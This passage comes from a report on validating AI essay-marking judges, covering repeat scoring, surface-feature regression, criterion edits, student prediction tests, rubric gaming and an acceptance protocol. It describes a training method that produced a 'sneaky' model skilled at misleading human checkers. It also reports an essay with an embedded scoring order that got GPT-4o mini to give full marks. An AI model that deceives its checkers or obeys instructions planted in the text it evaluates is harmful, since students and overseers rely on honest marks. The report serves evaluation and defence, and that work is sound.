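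Over the rounds, the helpful writer became more accurate and the checker became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful writer's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky writer's. The method made correct reasoning easier for people to follow, but also produced a model that was good at misleading them.

In a feedback tool, a writer model would give an essay a mark with reasons, and a checker model would read both the essay and the reasons and decide whether the mark was right. A "sneaky" writer model would defend wrong marks. Such training might discourage comments like "strengthen your analysis", which would fit almost any mark. But it needs several models, repeated rounds of training and a mark that everyone accepts as correct. That last requirement is easier to meet for mathematics problems, which have definite answers, than for essays, to which two markers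 may reasonably give different marks.

A cheaper method from Liao and colleagues (2026) revises the rules without changing the judge. One model searches for cases on which judges given different instructions disagree, and another revises the rules to settle them. Across 500 new cases, the two best revisions removed a conflict between the judge's verdicts in 18% and 21% of all cases, and introduced one in 4%. Both revisions stated which rules take priority. A teacher can do this by hand, for example by stating that an essay on the wrong topic fails whatever its style. A person should check any automatic revision, because it can make a rule clearer by changing the rule's meaning.

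### Whether training carries over to new assignments

A teacher who sets a new essay question needs a model that applies the criteria to work unlike its training examples. The studies differ in how closely their test data resembled their training data.

| Study | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonmoy and colleagues | Answers to 12 exam questions | Other answers to 11 of the same questions | QWK rose from 0.60 to 0.73 |
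| Jin and colleagues | Essays on eight writing tasks | Other essays on the same tasks | QWK of 0.80 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | One collection of X-rays | A Spanish collection | Answers that depended on wording fell from 13.6% to 7.8% |
| Imran and colleagues | One type of misleading hint | Five other types | Rate matching reduced hint-following in both models, copying answers in only one |

The two studies of student work didn't test new assignments. Their results show that a judge can learn to mark a known question, which is useful for a course that sets the same question every year. Even on known questions, Tonmoy and colleagues' best single model had a QWK of 0.89 on one and 0.00 on another, though each question had at most a few dozen marks. The X-ray training carried over in part, reducing the problem by 43% on the new collection and 70% on the original one.

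The content of the training examples may affect how well a model applies the criteria to new assignments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of behaviour improved their results on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why generalised better. This work concerned ethical conduct, so it offers only a hypothesis for marking, that a model trained on essays with marks and reasons tied to the criteria may handle new assignments better than one trained on essays with marks alone.

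A builder can test whether training carries over to new assignments by holding out whole assignments. With eight essay tasks, the builder trains one judge on marks alone and another on marks with reasons, using seven tasks, then tests both on the eighth and repeats this until each task has been held out once. The builder should run the same tests on the untrained model. Each test should measure accuracy, repeat consistency, rewording consistency and the response to planted flaws, because a judge that is consistent but not accurate on the new task may be giving all the essays nearly the same mark.

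## Verifying that the stated criteria are the ones applied and can be learned

An AI judge can write "explain your evidence" next to a score that is low more because of short sentences than because of missing explanations. The comment doesn't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at the score, so a tester has to look for the causes by analysing many scores together, by editing the work to see how the score changes, and by checking whether people who have read the feedback can predict the judge's next score.

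### Regressing scores on criteria and surface features

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of 608 assignments, mostly linguistic features such as vocabulary range and sentence structure, along with word count. Human marks correlated reliably with five of the features, while the weighted average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20. Part of this difference comes from the averaging, which cancels some of each model's noise and makes weak correlations easier to detect.

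They then condensed the features into six components and used these, along with the university, to predict the marks. This explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged machine marks, 32% to 36.5% in the marks from single models, and 11.1% in the human marks. The component for length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable relation to the human ones. Machine marks followed 29 of the 33 features more closely than human marks did at Manchester Metropolitan, but only 14 at Nottingham.

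Since longer essays often contain more argument, a correlation with length doesn't prove that a judge rewards length itself. To separate the two, the tester needs human scores on each criterion in the rubric and can then fit an equation such as:

judge's score = a + b₁ × explanation + b₂ × organisation + b₃ × language + c₁ × length + c₂ × sentence complexity

If the rubric gives explanation 40% of the mark and language 20%, b₁ should be about twice b₃ when the criteria share a scale. Compression shrinks all the b values, so their ratios matter more than their sizes. The c values should be close to zero. If c₁ is 4 marks per 500 words, the judge gives an essay 4 more marks than an equally good one that is 500 words shorter.

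Errors in the human criterion scores can make c₁ look larger than it is, because length then stands in for quality that the markers missed. Averaging two markers' scores reduces this. With 100 essays, the tester can reliably detect a feature that explains at least about 8% of the variance left over by the other terms, and with 50 essays the threshold rises to about 16%.

The tester should run the same regression on the human marks, which can also depend on surface features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five public datasets used to validate AI judges. Simple rules that used only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, so a judge can agree with such labels fairly often without assessing quality.

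Another method needs only human scores on each criterion. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) separates texts with similar scores on every criterion from texts whose score on one criterion differs from the rest. A judge that lets other criteria influence that score will be less accurate on the uneven texts. When general-purpose judges rated the factual consistency of news summaries, their correlation with human scores differed by 0.12 to 0.22 between the two groups. For a method that splits a summary into single claims and checks each against the source, the difference was 0.05 to 0.06 and not significant. Li and Chaturvedi found the problem in most settings across four kinds of text, though none was student work. A builder may be able to reduce the problem by having the judge check a criterion item by item.

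### Changing one criterion at a time

Editing the work gives stronger evidence of what causes a score. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, altered English learners' essays in eight ways, such as correcting the errors, simplifying the language or shuffling the sentences. They checked the rewrites by measuring seven properties of the texts, and found that correcting errors barely changed vocabulary and sentence complexity. Scores from older models based on BERT changed with errors and language complexity but changed little when sentences were shuffled, while scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 changed in all three cases.

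Testing a rubric also requires the judge to score each criterion separately. The table shows invented average changes for 20 essays on a four-level scale.

| Edit | Explanation | Organisation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentences that explain the evidence | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Shuffle the paragraphs | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Add grammatical errors | −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

If repeated scores on one criterion have a standard deviation of 0.4 levels, run-to-run noise alone can change the average by up to about 0.25. The 0.2 fall in the organisation score could therefore be chance, but the 0.6 fall in the explanation score after adding grammatical errors is too large to be. This judge marks down the reasoning of students who make language mistakes.

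A parent's blog post, *I ran over 1,000 API calls*, describes a small test of this kind. The writer added errors typical of intermediate learners of English to one borderline essay, kept the argument the same, and had four OpenAI models score it 20 times each. Three models lowered only the score for language conventions, as the rubric required. GPT-4o also took 0.45 points off organisation and 0.65 off evidence, each out of 4. One essay can't show how common the problem is, but anyone can repeat the test on their own tool in an afternoon.

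An edit meant to damage one criterion can also affect others. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, had a language model damage 26 strong English exam responses on one criterion at a time, which gave 104 damaged copies. Two trained graders compared each copy with its original and independently named the damaged criterion correctly every time. Huang and colleagues point out that this shows the intended damage was recognisable, but that something else could have changed as well. To check, the tester can have markers who don't know about the edits score the copies on every criterion. If the markers' organisation scores also fall after a language edit, the judge may be right to lower its organisation score too.

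Huang and colleagues also looked for separate criteria inside 25 small open-weight models. For each criterion, they defined a direction as the average difference between a model's internal activity on the original responses and on the damaged ones. They then added a direction to the activity while the model scored a damaged response. If the models handled grammar separately from vocabulary, adding the grammar direction should have raised the score of a response with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction did. The matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than a non-matching one, about 2% of its effect. These models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no instruction training, and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones, so the finding may not apply to commercial judges. It does show that a model can produce plausible overall scores without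 handling the criteria separately.

A judge may also miss edits that should change its verdict. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should have. They noticed overstatement more often when a claim covered more cases, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than when it became more emphatic. A tester checking a criterion such as "claims match the evidence" should therefore plant both kinds of overstatement.

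### Testing whether people can predict the score

Even if the judge applies the stated criteria, students may not be able to learn them from its feedback. Researchers who study explanations of AI use a direct test called simulatability, which measures how well a person can predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a template. Participants predicted how an AI would classify curves. During training they saw the AI's actual answer after each prediction, and in the test that followed they got no feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

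To test an essay tool, one group of students could read 12 essays with the judge's scores and comments, while another group reads the same essays with only the scores. Both groups then predict the judge's scores for 10 new essays. The tester compares each prediction with the judge's average score for that essay over about ten runs.

The tester should also calculate the error from guessing the judge's average score every time, because a judge that uses a narrow range of marks is easy to predict. Suppose that guess is wrong by 6 marks on average, while students who saw only scores are wrong by 5 and students who also saw comments are wrong by 3.5. Scores alone reduced the error by 17%, and scores with comments reduced it by 42%. If both groups had been wrong by 5, the comments would have taught the students nothing about how the judge scores. Asking students to write down the rule they used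 shows whether they learned the criterion or a proxy such as length.

People can greatly overestimate how well they understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, given its answer to a related question. When people also read the model's explanation, their accuracy was 63.4% rather than 61.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 700 questions, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A test of whether students can learn the criteria should therefore not rely on their ratings of how clear the feedback was.

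The participants' reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Participants did worse when the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer, and some abandoned a correct prediction because of it. Similarly, a marking tool's comment that "this paragraph gives no reason why more lodging houses mean more working families" is more likely to carry over to the next essay than a fluent account of the essay's general strengths.

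### Simulated learners

A language model could play the student at almost no cost, but such tests can mislead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another model would classify texts. On several datasets, these simulators were right over 70% of the time without seeing any examples or explanations. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, because the other model had misclassified half of the texts. The simulators seem mostly to have classified the texts themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the other model. Explanations changed their predictions little.

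The risk is greater with essays because models from different companies make similar marking errors. A simulated student could predict a judge's score by marking the essay without using the feedback, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the feedback had worked. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral labels to prevent this shortcut, but the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which label stood for which class. Similarly, a comment that calls an essay "a solid upper second" reveals the mark without teaching anything.

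Other results disagree about whether explanations help simulators. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions over a baseline without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain with five simulators, and training a model to explain itself better helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, and people's accuracy by two points on a smaller set of questions. The simulators' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

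Simulated students also behave differently from real ones. According to earlier research reviewed in *StudentSim* (2026), they solve different numbers of problems and make different kinds of errors, and teachers find them too attentive and too articulate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) warns that their answers can become more organised over a conversation without learning. Builders can use simulated students to find confusing comments before a trial, provided they always include a comparison run without the feedback, but they should test with real people whether the criteria can be learned.

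### Criteria that are easy to satisfy

If students can learn a criterion quickly, they may also be able to satisfy it without improving the work. The blog post tested this with a version of the borderline essay that repeated phrases from the rubric, used words such as "notwithstanding" and cited an invented Stanford study. Three of the four models gave it 10 out of 10, and the fourth raised its score by more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric lowered the original essay's score from 8.40 to 6.15 but didn't lower the altered version's, so the advantage of gaming the rubric grew from 1.60 points to 3.85.

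Larger tests on peer review had similar results. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), changing papers' presentation but not their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores across several models. Reframing how a reader understands the paper worked much better than polishing its appearance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a fully automatic cosmetic rewrite costs about $0.25 a paper. In that study, AI scores correlated 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, so an author who learned to raise one AI reviewer's scores would probably get higher scores from others too.

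It can be hard to tell whether a higher score comes from gaming the reviewer or from improving the work. *Review Arcade* (2026) put papers through ten rounds of AI review and superficial editing, and their scores rose significantly. The study leaves open whether the papers had improved, since clearer writing is a real gain. Scores did not rise substantially when the editing model was free to invent evidence, possibly because the invented evidence contradicted the rest of the paper.

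The criteria that are easiest to game tend to be the easiest to check. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked six Korean student essays and 24 AI essays with the same 100-point rubric. The AI essays scored higher on formal features and organisation, while the student essays did at least as well on creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed least. Dropping the criteria that readers disagree about would make a rubric more consistent but also easier to game.

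Students can't always game a scoring system. The one that Walsh and Ivan tested, for example, largely resisted padding. The marking instructions should also tell the model to judge the student's text and never follow instructions in it. In the blog post's test, GPT-4o mini gave 10 out of 10 to an essay containing an order to do so, but both GPT-5.2 models ignored the order.

### Blind marking of revised work

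Human marks on students' revisions can reveal gaming that doesn't show up in the judge's own scores. The tester collects first and final drafts from students who used the tool, removes names and dates, and mixes the drafts. Each marker gets only one draft from each student, because a marker who saw both would know which came later. The markers should not know the judge's scores.

Suppose the average mark rises between drafts from 58 to 66 with the AI judge, but only from 58 to 60 with human markers. A judge that uses a narrower range of marks than human markers would normally show a smaller gain, so the larger gain suggests that students have learned what earns high marks from the judge. The tester should read the essays where the two gains differ most and look for a shared trick, such as rubric phrases copied into the introduction.

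With 40 students and two markers per draft, the test can reliably detect an average gain of about 2 marks or more if a single marker's error has a standard deviation of 5 marks. Differences in how much students improve will raise that minimum. A course could copy Contractor and Reyes's marking procedure. Their graders passed a comprehension check, studied two example essays with scores and reasons, and marked five essays each without knowing which group had written them. Three or four graders marked each essay.

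Blind human marking of even a sample of the revisions in the economics trial by Lu and colleagues would have shown how much of the 5-point advantage a human reader could see. The gains reported for the writing tool in *eRevise+RF* (2025) are better supported. People annotated 516 essays by hand and found that the specificity of the evidence rose by 3.0 points between the first and second drafts, compared with 3.4 points by the system's count.

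### An acceptance protocol for one course

A course team has to run these tests on its own assignments. Corsi and colleagues found that the models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the difference in grade mix explained only 0.4 of that. The limits below are starting points for a 100-mark scale with 10-mark grade bands, and a course can adjust them if it records its reasons before seeing the results.

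| Test | Sample | Practice feedback | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scoring | 50 works, five runs | Standard deviation of 3 marks or less, with three runs averaged | 0.5 or less after averaging |
| Accuracy | 100 works, two blind markers | Average error of 5 marks or less for weak, middling and strong work | Error no larger than the gap between the markers |
| Rewording | 40 works, five runs per version | Harmless edits typically move the score 3 marks or less | 1 mark or less |
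| Planted flaws | 40 works | Comment names at least 80% of the flaws | Score also falls wherever the markers' does |
| Surface features | The same 100 works | No feature outside the rubric typically worth more than 2 marks | 1 mark |
| Single-criterion edits | 20 works per criterion | Other criteria move by less than 0.25 levels | The same |
| Prediction by students | 25 per group | Comments beat scores alone | Optional |
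| Blind marking of revisions | 40 students | Human marks rise at least half as much as the judge's | Only if students can resubmit |

Students can ignore bad practice feedback or ask a teacher about it, so the main danger is that it misleads them about whether a draft has improved. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 marks and each draft is scored three times, a gain of 5 marks stands out from noise. The tests of flaws, prediction and revision matter most for practice feedback, along with a check on advice overlap. A judge that fails on accuracy but passes these checks could still give comments without a score.

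The limits are stricter for final marks because they can change a degree, and the judge has to be at least as good as the markers it would replace. If works are spread evenly across a 10-mark band, a standard deviation of 0.5 marks puts about 4% of them in a different band from the one their long-run average belongs in. A standard deviation of 3 marks would put about 24% in a different band. Accuracy will usually be harder to achieve than consistency. The three models in the university study matched the human degree class on between 34% and 62% of assignments, depending on the model and university. A judge with that accuracy should not set a mark alone.

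Having a person approve an AI judge's mark is a weak safeguard. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI, and their final marks were 22% further from the right answer. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, suggests that the person and the AI mark separately, which avoids this anchoring. The person's mark should stand, with a second marker reviewing large disagreements. This saves no marking time, but it can catch human mistakes.

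Marking 100 works twice at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours. A small course can test a practice tool with 50 works, though the test will miss weaker effects. A company that serves many courses needs more works. Walsh and Ivan found by simulation that they needed at least 500 responses to estimate an edit's effect to within about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The team should repeat the scoring tests when any of these things happens:

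- The model version, prompt, rubric or answer format changes. Sunkavalli found that paraphrasing the rubric changed the order of the judges from harsh to lenient considerably on English essays.
- The anchor set's scores shift by more than the limit for accuracy allows.
- The course sets a new type of assignment or admits a noticeably different group of students.
- The judge's scores rise over a term while a blind-marked sample does not.
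- Two or more students successfully contest the same kind of judgment.

A change to the rubric or comments also calls for a new prediction test, because students will have to learn something different.

### Records that let a student contest a judgment

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student complaints body for England and Wales, cannot overrule academic judgement, meaning a decision for which an expert's opinion is essential. As Wonkhe explains, it can still examine whether an expert made that judgement, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. In one of its cases, an MBA student alleged that AI had written their dissertation feedback. The Office gave more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI detection tool. When a model is part of the marking process, the marker's memory may not be enough to establish how the mark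 was decided.

For every score, the tool should store the submitted text, the date, the model version and settings, the full instructions and rubric, and every run's score and comment, including runs it did not show. For a final mark, the record should also contain the human marker's own mark and reasons, when the marker entered them, and when the marker first saw the judge's score. The course should publish its test results so that students can see, for example, that the judge tends to underrate strong essays.

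The student also needs something specific to dispute. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that fixes the rubric in advance and makes the judge explain, for each criterion, why the score is not one level higher or lower. For the first Marsley paragraph, the judge might write "Level 2: it has a claim and evidence, so it is above level 1, but no reason connects the lodging houses to working families, so it is below level 3." This may not be how the model arrived at the score, but anyone can check the explanation against the paragraph. A student who thinks the reason is there can point to the sentence, and a marker who hasn't seen the judge's score can decide whether that sentence makes the connection.
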